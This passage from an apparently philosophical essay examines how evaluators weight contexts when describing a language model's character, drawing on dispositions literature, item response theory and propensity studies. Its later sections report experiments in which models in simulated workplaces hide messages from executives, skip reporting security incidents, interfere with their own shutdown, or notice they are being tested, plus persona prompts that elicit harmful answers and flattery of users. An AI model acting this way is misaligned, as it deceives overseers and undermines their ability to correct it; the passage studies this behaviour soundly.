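This distinction helps to interpret the adversarial weighting. Putting all the weight on the worst context measures something like breakability, meaning whether the model can play Rogue at all and, if so, how reliably someone could make it do so. A model might always play Rogue in response to one strange string and never otherwise. Its worst-case Rogue share would be 1, twice model A's 0.50, although it resembles the block and model A is more like the glass. If a long enough context can bring out almost any persona, as the Bayesian account suggests, then almost every model is "breakable" in this sense. "Deceitful" seems closer to "fragile", since one odd failure doesn't establish that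 a model is deceitful.

The comparison with the block is limited because attackers look for a model's weak spot on purpose. A weak corner hardly matters in a block that people drop only by accident. A developer still needs to know about the strange string, even though Vetter's view gives a reason to leave it out of a description of character.

### Is an instruction to play a villain a stimulus, a background condition or a mask?

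It is easy to tell the blow that strikes a glass from the packing that protects it. In a prompt, an instruction to play a villain and the request that follows are tokens in the same string. Both are outside the model's parameters, so Lewis's distinction between a thing and its surroundings doesn't separate them, and the instruction could fill any of the three roles.

The request for role-play could be the stimulus. Then the disposition is to play a villain when asked, and only requests for role-play count as cases. Model A has this disposition with probability 0.40. This disposition is much like an actor's skill, and having it doesn't make a model malicious.

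Alternatively, the instruction could be part of the background. The stimulus is then whatever the user says afterwards, and the instruction is one of the circumstances in which the model receives it, like the temperature of the room when someone strikes a glass. If this background is ordinary, role-play keeps its usual weight. If it isn't, an evaluator should leave role-play out and rescale the other weights.

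Finally, the instruction could be a mask that hides the model's usual persona, as packing hides fragility. In that case role-play requests still count, but the evaluator should ask how model A would have replied without the instruction. Suppose that without it they would all have been ordinary requests. These are the resulting persona distributions for the companion app, where role-play makes up 29% of use:

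| How the evaluator treats the instruction | Helper | Flatterer | Rogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus (only role-play counts) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary background | 0.693 | 0.186 | 0.121 |
| Abnormal background | 0.772 | 0.221 | 0.007 |
| Mask | 0.829 | 0.166 | 0.005 |

Rogue's share is 80 times as large in the first row as in the last, although the model, the app and its users are the same. The last row also depends on what kind of conversation replaces role-play when the mask is removed. If people who ask for role-play would otherwise have had personal conversations, Flatterer's share is 0.244 instead of 0.166.

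The idea of a mask fits Helper better than Rogue. The instruction stops Helper from appearing, as packing stops a glass from breaking. But the instruction makes Rogue appear, so for Rogue it is a mimic, like the Hater of Styrofoam. Lewis responded to that example by requiring a direct and standard process, and one could require the same here. Perhaps the villain in a requested story comes about in the wrong way, and so doesn't manifest malice. To apply this test, researchers would need to know whether the model produces requested and unrequested villains by the same internal process. They would also have to decide whether the process matters, as it does for fragility, or only the result, as with a lethal virus.

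How to treat a role-play instruction probably depends on the trait. If the trait is a wish to harm people, playing a villain in a user's detective story is weak evidence of it, and calling the instruction a mimic seems fair. If the trait is a readiness to give dangerous help, the instruction is much less reason to discount the behavior, because a working recipe for poison is just as dangerous when a fictional chemist gives it. Lu and colleagues found that an assigned persona can make models give harmful answers far more often.

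### Can a disposition depend on a thing's surroundings?

Lewis holds that dispositions are intrinsic. If two things are exactly alike in themselves and subject to the same laws of nature, they have the same dispositions. In his example, Willie is a weak pacifist with a very big brother who is strong and willing to fight. Anyone who bothers Willie will regret it, but Lewis attributes the danger to the brother. Similarly, if the companion app becomes safe because a filter deletes Rogue's replies, the safety should be attributed to the filter.

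If character is a disposition, and Lewis is right that intrinsically identical things have the same dispositions, then a copy of model A in the general assistant has the same character as a copy in the companion app. Deployment weighting gives the two copies different shares of Rogue, so on this view it can't be measuring character.

Some philosophers deny that all dispositions are intrinsic. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, argues that vulnerability is extrinsic, meaning that it depends partly on a thing's surroundings, and McKitrick (2003) adds weight, visibility and recognizability. A city can become more vulnerable without changing itself if its allies remove the defenses outside its borders. A key can lose its disposition to open a particular front door when the owner changes the lock. One can reply that the key was only ever disposed to open locks of a certain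 type, and still is, but McKitrick thinks this reply fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also concludes that not all dispositions are intrinsic. Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, disagrees, partly because a theory without extrinsic dispositions is simpler and partly because an object seems to have its dispositions even in a world that contains nothing else.

If McKitrick is right, a defender of deployment weighting can treat Rogue's share in the companion app as an extrinsic disposition of model A, comparable to a city's vulnerability. That answers the objection that a disposition can't depend on customers, but it doesn't establish that character is this kind of disposition. Vetter notes that when a word names an extrinsic disposition, it is fairly settled which outside facts matter. For vulnerability, these include defenses and enemies. "Character" doesn't seem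 to work like that. The nurse's kindness didn't depend on the ward, so the everyday use of the word appears to fit Lewis's view. "Safe for our customers" is more like "vulnerable", and deployment weighting suits it well.

The intrinsic view excludes any weighting that differs between two copies of the same parameters, but someone who is sure that character is intrinsic still has to choose among several others. Two copies have the same character if evaluators weight the four kinds of context equally, use the model's own probabilities, or count only the single worst context. The same is true if evaluators apply a fixed record of real use to every model in every product, much as demographers apply one standard population to every country.

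### Why people agree about glass

People seldom argue about whether a champagne glass is fragile, even though nobody has a measure over possible falls, partly because most measures would give the same answer. Champagne glasses break more easily than tumblers, and tumblers more easily than bricks, in almost any sample of knocks and falls. This near-dominance is typical of everyday objects, and exceptions like the concrete block are rare outside philosophy. That is why Manley and Wasserman can tolerate some vagueness, and Vetter can allow any varied set of cases that fits our firm intuitions.

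Comparisons between language models are less stable, as the reversals between models A and B and in published tests of sycophancy showed. People also have few firm intuitions to check a weighting against. They have known for thousands of years which pots need careful handling, but most have used chatbots for only a few years and in only a few kinds of conversation.

People also use the word "fragile" for a shared purpose. As Manley and Wasserman observe, we handle fragile things with care because we know that many kinds of rough treatment would break them. Movers, shopkeepers and dishwashers all want much the same warning, but people want different warnings about a language model. A school choosing a tutor may worry most about flattery in long conversations, while a bank may worry about strangers trying to manipulate the model. If both ask whether model A is trustworthy, they have different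 contexts in mind.

Specialists can develop their own standards for which conditions are ordinary, as physicists have for superconductivity. On Choi's proposal, the physicists' standards then determine what "superconductivity" means. People who build, test and use language models haven't agreed on comparable standards. Evaluators disagree even about whether to count requested role-play as evidence of a model's character.

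## Can a model's character be described without choosing a weighting?

Four alternatives to averaging over contexts are useful for some purposes, but each still requires evaluators to choose contexts at some point. Evaluators who can't agree on which contexts count could report a model's behavior in each context separately, estimate a stable trait behind the varied behavior, measure only how a change of context alters the behavior, or ascribe character to single conversations instead of models.

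### Reporting each context separately

The simplest proposal is to publish only model A's table. Model A plays Rogue half the time under hostile prompts and never in ordinary requests, whatever weights we give those contexts. If conditional probabilities are more basic than unconditional ones, as Hájek argues, the table is a complete description. Anyone who needs a single figure can supply their own weights. For example, a tutoring company that expects 80% ordinary requests, 15% personal conversations, 4% role-play and 1% hostile prompts can calculate that Flatterer's share will be 0.074 and Rogue's 0.021.

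Personality psychology offers a precedent. In 1968 Walter Mischel argued that people's behavior varies so much between situations that broad traits predict it poorly. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (1995), Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed that this variation has a stable pattern, which they described with if-then statements. For example, one child might lash out if other children tease him but accept correction from adults, while another does the reverse. The two could be equally aggressive on average, so the average would hide the difference between them. A model's conditional profile is similarly a set of if-then statements, with probabilities attached.

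In *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001), William Fleeson describes a person by a distribution of states as well as by its average. A state is how extraverted or careful, for example, someone is being at a given moment. People report their states several times a day for a few weeks, and each person's reports form a distribution. Individuals vary a great deal from moment to moment, but the center of each person's distribution stays much the same from week to week. Such a distribution is the closest human counterpart of a persona distribution, and it can be measured without drawing up a list of situations.

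Fleeson's method still uses weights, because each situation counts in proportion to the time the person spends in it. Suppose Nora's extraversion is 6 on a seven-point scale when she is with friends and 3 when she is at her desk. If she spends 30% of her waking hours with friends and the rest at her desk, her average is 3.9. If she retires and spends 80% of them with friends, it rises to 5.4, although she responds to each situation as before. The method is deployment weighting with hours of life in place of prompts. Some of the stability from week to week may be due to most people's weeks being alike.

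This weighting is easier to defend for Nora than for model A. People partly choose their situations, and Nora may see her friends so often because she is outgoing, in which case her timetable is evidence about her character. A chatbot doesn't choose who writes to it or what they ask, although its replies may influence what they ask next. An AI agent that picks its own next step in a long task is somewhat more like Nora.

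If-then statements avoid weighting situations against each other, but someone still has to define each situation. Model A's table has one row for all hostile prompts, and the example assumed that Model A responds to them all alike. Suppose instead that Rogue appears 90% of the time after slow persuasion and 10% of the time after single-message tricks. The row's value for Rogue is 0.50 with equal numbers of each, but 0.30 with three tricks for every attempt at persuasion. Each row is therefore a persona distribution with its own weighting, which usually comes from whatever prompts the evaluator happened to write. Splitting the rows reduces this problem, but eliminating it would require a separate row for each exact prompt, and that table would be too large to fill in or read.

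A full profile also settles few comparisons, because the more rows a table has, the less likely it is that one model dominates another.

### Estimating a trait behind the answers

A shorter description would be more useful if it also predicted behavior in contexts that nobody has tested. Schools face a similar problem when pupils sit different exams. The percentage of correct answers depends on how hard the questions were, so test designers use item response theory, which estimates a pupil's ability while allowing for difficulty. Its standard formula is:

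P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the pupil's ability, b is the difficulty of the question (the "item"), and a controls how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises as ability passes difficulty. A pupil whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

More ability never hurts, but too much caution can be as bad as too little. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore adapted the formula to propensities, which are systematic tendencies such as biases or personality-like traits. They give each item an interval from l to u, the range of propensity levels at which a model will probably choose well. Success then depends on being above the lower limit and below the upper one:

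P(success) = A · σ(a′(θ − l)) · σ(a′(u − θ))

Here r is half the width of the interval, a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, and A = 1 / σ(a′r)². These two adjustments make the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the interval and close to 0.5 at either end, however wide the interval is. For example, if a = 1 and the interval runs from −2 to +2, the probability of success is 1 at a level of 0, 0.90 at 1, 0.54 at 2 and 0.17 at 3.

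One test item offers a researcher a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400, or a 75.2% chance of $515. The gamble is worth about $387 on average, so the guaranteed $500 is the best choice. A model with a strong taste for risk would gamble anyway, but one with a mild taste for risk, or any degree of caution, would take the $500. On a scale of risk aversion from −3 to +3, the item's interval, the range in which a model would choose correctly, is −1 to +3. After a model has answered many such items, maximum likelihood estimation finds the level of risk aversion, θ, that makes its whole set of successes and failures most probable.

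Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-4o and o1, on 1,412 items. The items covered risk aversion, extraversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. GPT-4.1 assigned the intervals using written rubrics. Each model answered once without a system prompt and once under each of seven system prompts, which requested levels of a propensity ranging from one extreme to the other. For most combinations of model and propensity, the correlation between the estimated and requested levels was at least 0.9. Without a system prompt, the models differed widely. Llama 3.2 had a risk aversion of −2.79, which is close to reckless, and Llama 3.3 had 0.78.

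The researchers also trained classifiers to predict which questions a model would answer correctly. All the classifiers used information about how much each question demanded of 18 capabilities, and some also used information about its demands on propensities. On benchmarks not used in training, the extra information raised accuracy by 0.019 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On benchmarks used in training, it produced no significant gain. The improvement was small, but it came in the harder test, on benchmarks not designed with propensities in mind.

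### When is the estimate independent of the items?

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticize ordinary propensity scores for depending on the mix of situations in a benchmark, and they show how their method can avoid this. In a simulated example, the true level is −1.5 and the items' intervals lie unevenly around it. A simple method, which picks the level whose surrounding items have the highest success rate, gives −1.09. Maximum likelihood gives −1.51 because it compares each answer with the probability the formula predicts for that item. Choosing different items would make this estimate more or less precise but would not shift it systematically.

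This works if the formula and the intervals are right and the model has the same level in every item. For character, the last condition is the doubtful one. Suppose a model's level of flattery is 0 in work requests and 2 in personal conversations. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every item have an upper limit of 1 and no lower limit, and let a = 1. The chance of passing an item is then σ(1 − θ), which is 73% for work requests and 27% for personal conversations. An evaluator who assumes a single level will get these estimates:

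| Personal conversations among the items | Pass rate | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0.22 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 32% | 1.78 |

A larger test would only make each estimate more precise. Its mix of items would still act as a weighting, as it does in a plain average.

There is good evidence that levels change with context. The high correlations in the experiment mean that a system prompt can move most models a long way along the scale. The default level is the level without a system prompt, but commercial products usually have one. Someone who wants to know how cautious a model will be in a bank's app needs its level under the bank's system prompt.

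The quality of the fits also varied. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues report a pseudo-R², which is 1 when the curve fits the answers perfectly and near 0 when it explains almost nothing. It was 1.00 for GPT-4o when the system prompt demanded an extreme preference for red or for blue. For default risk aversion, it was −0.03 for GPT-4o and 0.00 for Nvidia's Nemotron. A single level therefore describes an exaggerated character very well but explains hardly anything about these two models' ordinary attitude to risk. The poor fits could be due to changes of level between items or to badly placed intervals.

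Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, extended the approach to a larger set of 8,376 items covering 28 propensities, among them agreeableness, need for power and Machiavellianism. For each propensity they chose ten contexts based on high-risk scenarios, such as financial advice and cybersecurity, which again gives a list of kinds of context. This choice does not matter if a model is equally cooperative in every context, but if it cooperates more readily in an emergency than when planning a party, the battery will measure its conduct in emergencies. Romero and colleagues leave the effects of context, and the stability of propensities over several turns, to later research.

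GPT-4o wrote each item to fit an intended interval. As a check, GPT-5.1 then judged each item's interval without knowing the intended one. The two intervals matched exactly for 30.5% of the items, and to within one level at both ends for 83.2%. The intervals fix the scale, so if every limit were one level too high, every estimate would be too. The differences nearly cancelled out over the whole battery, but for universalism (concern for the welfare of all people) only 54.4% of the intervals agreed to within one level. Agreement doesn't prove that either interval is right, since the same rubrics guided both the writing and the judging.

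A stronger check would be to estimate a trait in some kinds of context and use it to predict behavior in others. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a test like this on beliefs. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains, such as patients who might have kidney disease, and asked 16 questions about every case. Some questions asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision or offered a bet. From the answers to some of the questions, they inferred a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief about that case. They then used it to predict the other answers:

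log odds of a "yes" to question j = αⱼ + βⱼ · log(z / (1 − z))

For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. They remained accurate for entire domains and ways of framing a decision that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the formula. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. Less capable models were much harder to predict.

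One hidden quantity can account for a capable model's answers to differently worded questions about the same patient. A single quantity may not account for flattery. A model could have steady beliefs about kidney disease and still flatter lonely people more than busy ones, and Trhlik and colleagues found that the preferences models express shift with the task. But an evaluator could test flattery the same way, by estimating a model's level of flattery from work requests alone and then predicting its replies in personal conversations. If the predictions held up, one number would describe the model's flattery in both settings, however often each occurs.

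### Measuring what changes the behavior

One can measure how behavior differs between contexts instead of looking for something that stays the same across them. In model A, Flatterer gives 3% of the replies to ordinary requests and 30% of the replies in personal conversations. The odds of Flatterer (the probability that it appears divided by the probability that it doesn't) are 0.03 / 0.97 = 0.031 for ordinary requests and 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.429 in personal conversations. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 13.9. In model B the rates are 10% and 15%, and the odds ratio is 1.6. A personal conversation therefore raises the odds of Flatterer far more in model A than in model B, and we can say so without deciding how common personal conversations are.

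Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues built their study of misbehavior around this idea. One of their reasons is that changes are better than rates for testing explanations. Suppose a model interferes with its own shutdown in a test. It might have a general tendency to protect itself, or the test might be so contrived that it could have produced almost any behavior. The rate of interference fits both explanations. An experiment that changes only whether the model is under threat can help tell them apart.

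Järviniemi and colleagues placed 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces where the models had a chance to do something unsanctioned, such as hiding a message from a chief executive or failing to report a security incident. They varied 12 factors independently. Six of these they call strategic, because they affect whether misbehavior would serve a goal:

- whether the model has a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what the company wants
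- whether someone plans to replace or restrict the model
- whether people will review its actions
- whether the misbehavior would achieve anything
- whether its reasoning is private

The non-strategic factors include instructions to avoid misaligned behavior, instructions to act independently, the date, and the amount of irrelevant material. From 628,653 samples, the researchers estimated the effect of each factor with a logistic regression:

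log odds of unsanctioned behavior = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

The intercept b is the starting point for a given model in a given workplace, and each c is the amount one factor adds or subtracts. If introducing a goal conflict adds 0.69, it multiplies the odds of misbehavior by e^0.69, or about 2. A model that misbehaved 10% of the time would then misbehave 18% of the time, and one that misbehaved 1% of the time would go to 2%.

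Strategic and non-strategic factors explained misbehavior about equally well. The researchers measured how much adding the strategic factors improved an empty regression and one that already contained the other six factors, then averaged the two results. The strategic share was slightly over half overall and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data, with no clear trend as models became more capable. Stated goals and goal conflicts were the most consistent influences. Where either had a clear effect in a particular model and workplace, it increased misbehavior 92% of the time. Whether the misbehavior would achieve anything made little difference. This is some evidence that these models weren't carefully pursuing outcomes, although the cues for this factor were subtler than most. The newest models in the study were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which their developers have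 since replaced.

### Circular analysis

Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehavior in the first versions of their tests, so they changed the tests until some appeared. They warn that this can lead to circular analysis, in which a researcher measures an effect with the same test they adjusted to produce it. For example, a researcher might repeatedly rewrite a test that includes a threat to replace the model until the model misbehaves, then remove the threat and see the misbehavior decline. This decline is weak evidence that the model was protecting itself, because the researcher selected a version that happened to produce misbehavior with the threat in place, and almost any change to it would probably have reduced the misbehavior.

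Luck alone can produce this pattern. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time in each of 20 versions of a test, whether or not the version includes a threat, and a researcher runs each version 20 times with the threat. There is a 79% chance that the model will misbehave in at least 15% of the runs of at least one version. If the researcher then reruns that version without the threat, the expected rate is 5%, so the threat will seem to have at least tripled the rate of misbehavior.

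Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by testing their changes on random combinations of the 12 factors and on randomly chosen models, instead of the one combination most likely to cause trouble. They think this makes their comparisons between factors sound. They are less sure how well the results carry over to natural settings, since they still designed every workplace to bring out misbehavior. Outputs from several Claude models also often mentioned that the model might be in a test.

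### How interactions bring the weighting back

Like any experiment with several factors, this one needed a distribution over combinations of settings. Järviniemi and colleagues included a goal conflict in 75% of the samples and a human reviewer in 25%, because they expected this to produce more misbehavior. They state that "there is no canonical choice of a sampling distribution", since even a uniform one depends on which options the researchers included. Giving each kind of prompt equal weight has the same weakness.

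The choice of weighting should affect the regression estimates much less than it affects an average. If each factor adds a fixed amount to the log odds regardless of the other factors, extra samples with a goal conflict change how precise the estimates are but don't systematically raise or lower them. An evaluator could then describe a model by its 12 effects and let others choose the weights.

This stops being true if factors interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the setting of another. For two factors that are either present (1) or absent (0), the formula becomes:

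log odds = b + c₁F₁ + c₂F₂ + d · F₁F₂

The effect of the first factor is now c₁ when the second is absent and c₁ + d when it is present. Suppose a personal topic doubles the odds of flattery in a short conversation and multiplies them by eight in a long one. An evaluator who wants one odds ratio for personal topics has to combine the two figures. Averaging the effects on the log scale gives about 2.3 if 10% of the test conversations are long, 4 if half are, and 7 if 90% are. The evaluator could report both figures instead, but 12 factors form 66 pairs, plus larger combinations, and the report would soon become a conditional profile again.

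It isn't clear how strong such interactions are in real models. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for a few in one exploratory test, found nothing significant and didn't pursue the question, partly because they expect interactions to be smaller than the main effects. But their pooled results depend on the choice of workplaces. When they left out four workplaces where the "misbehavior" was debatable, the effects of stated goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models. Much of the original effect of goal conflicts came from a single workplace, where a user asks an assistant to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Recent Claude models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but often asked the user for clarification instead when there was one.

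The researchers therefore had to decide how much each workplace should count. Three of the 11 were variations on one scenario, and giving each full weight would have tripled that scenario's influence. They gave each of the three a weight of 1/√3, or about 0.58, for a combined weight of about 1.7. They call this kind of reweighting "somewhat unprincipled" but preferable to letting the number of samples determine the weights.

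Odds ratios also leave out how often a behavior happens. One model might flatter in 0.1% of ordinary requests and 0.2% of personal conversations, while another flatters in 40% and 57%. The odds ratio is about 2 for both, but few people would say they are equally prone to flattery. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs a rate in some context, or an average over several. For Rogue in model A, the odds in ordinary requests are 0, so no finite odds ratio describes the change from ordinary requests to hostile prompts.

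### Does only a conversation have a character?

One could also deny that models have characters at all. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. He compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which employees have one set of memories for the office and another for home.

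Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, list three reasons Chalmers gives against identifying the model with the entity we talk to. A model is an abstract mathematical function, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently across contexts that no coherent description fits it. The third reason is close to the weighting problem, but Chalmers treats it as a reason to identify the entity with something other than the model. He wants the entity to persist through a conversation and to have apparent beliefs and desires that fit together, and a conversation meets both conditions better than a model does.

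If character is a property of individual conversations, there is much less to average. Describing a conversation about a user's bereavement doesn't require knowing how often other people send hostile prompts. But a single conversation still contains many contexts to weight, because each turn adds to what the model receives. Beckmann and Butlin point out that a user can trick a model into behaving as if it had suddenly acquired a new character. If Helper gives the first 15 replies in a conversation and Rogue gives the last five, Rogue's share is 0.25 when every reply counts equally and 1 when only the latest counts.

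The boundaries of a conversation are also open to dispute. Some products pass a difficult question to a different model partway through a conversation. Chalmers would say that the user is still talking to the same entity, because the new model continues from the conversation so far. Beckmann and Butlin would count two entities. In their example, a model writing a rhyme for "grab it" has planned to end the line with "rabbit" before starting it. A second model that took over mid-line would receive the words written so far but not the internal state representing the plan, and it might end the line with "habit".

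Beckmann and Butlin also suggest that personas could help decide what counts as one individual. The individual might be the model while it enacts a particular persona, either within one conversation or across all of them. This handles sudden changes well, because Helper and Rogue in the conversation above would be two individuals, each with a fairly coherent character. How much Rogue there is in model A then becomes a question of how often Rogue appears, which depends on the contexts.

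Keeling and Street (2026) argue in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that a character emerges between the user and the model, as each tries to predict the other, rather than inside the model. They find it plausible that such a character is real, because we can predict the conversation more efficiently by ascribing beliefs and desires to the character than by describing the underlying computation. On their account, users help to make these characters, so we would expect model A to take part in different ones in the companion app and in the general assistant. Keeling and Street's main opponent, the philosopher Jonathan Birch, holds that the persisting character is an illusion, because separate machines in different places may process successive steps of the same conversation.

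These views may be right about what a user talks to. Beckmann and Butlin are partly concerned with moral status, and one can ask which entities deserve protection without ranking models. But a company has to choose a model before the conversations it cares about have happened. Suppose it is choosing between models A and B for the companion app, where each conversation consists of a single reply. Model A would produce about 121 Rogue conversations in every 1,000 and model B about 15. The company has a good reason to prefer model B, but on a conversation-level view it can say only that model B leads to fewer conversations with a bad character, not that the two models differ in character. It also had to weight contexts according to use in the companion app to get these figures. For the general assistant, they would be about 12 and between 1 and 2.

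Developers have the same difficulty, because they train a set of parameters. Retraining model A to play Rogue less often changes the model before anyone starts a new conversation. A defender of the conversation-level view could call this a change in the model's tendency to produce certain characters. But to say how large the change is, the developer would have to specify which conversations to measure it in.
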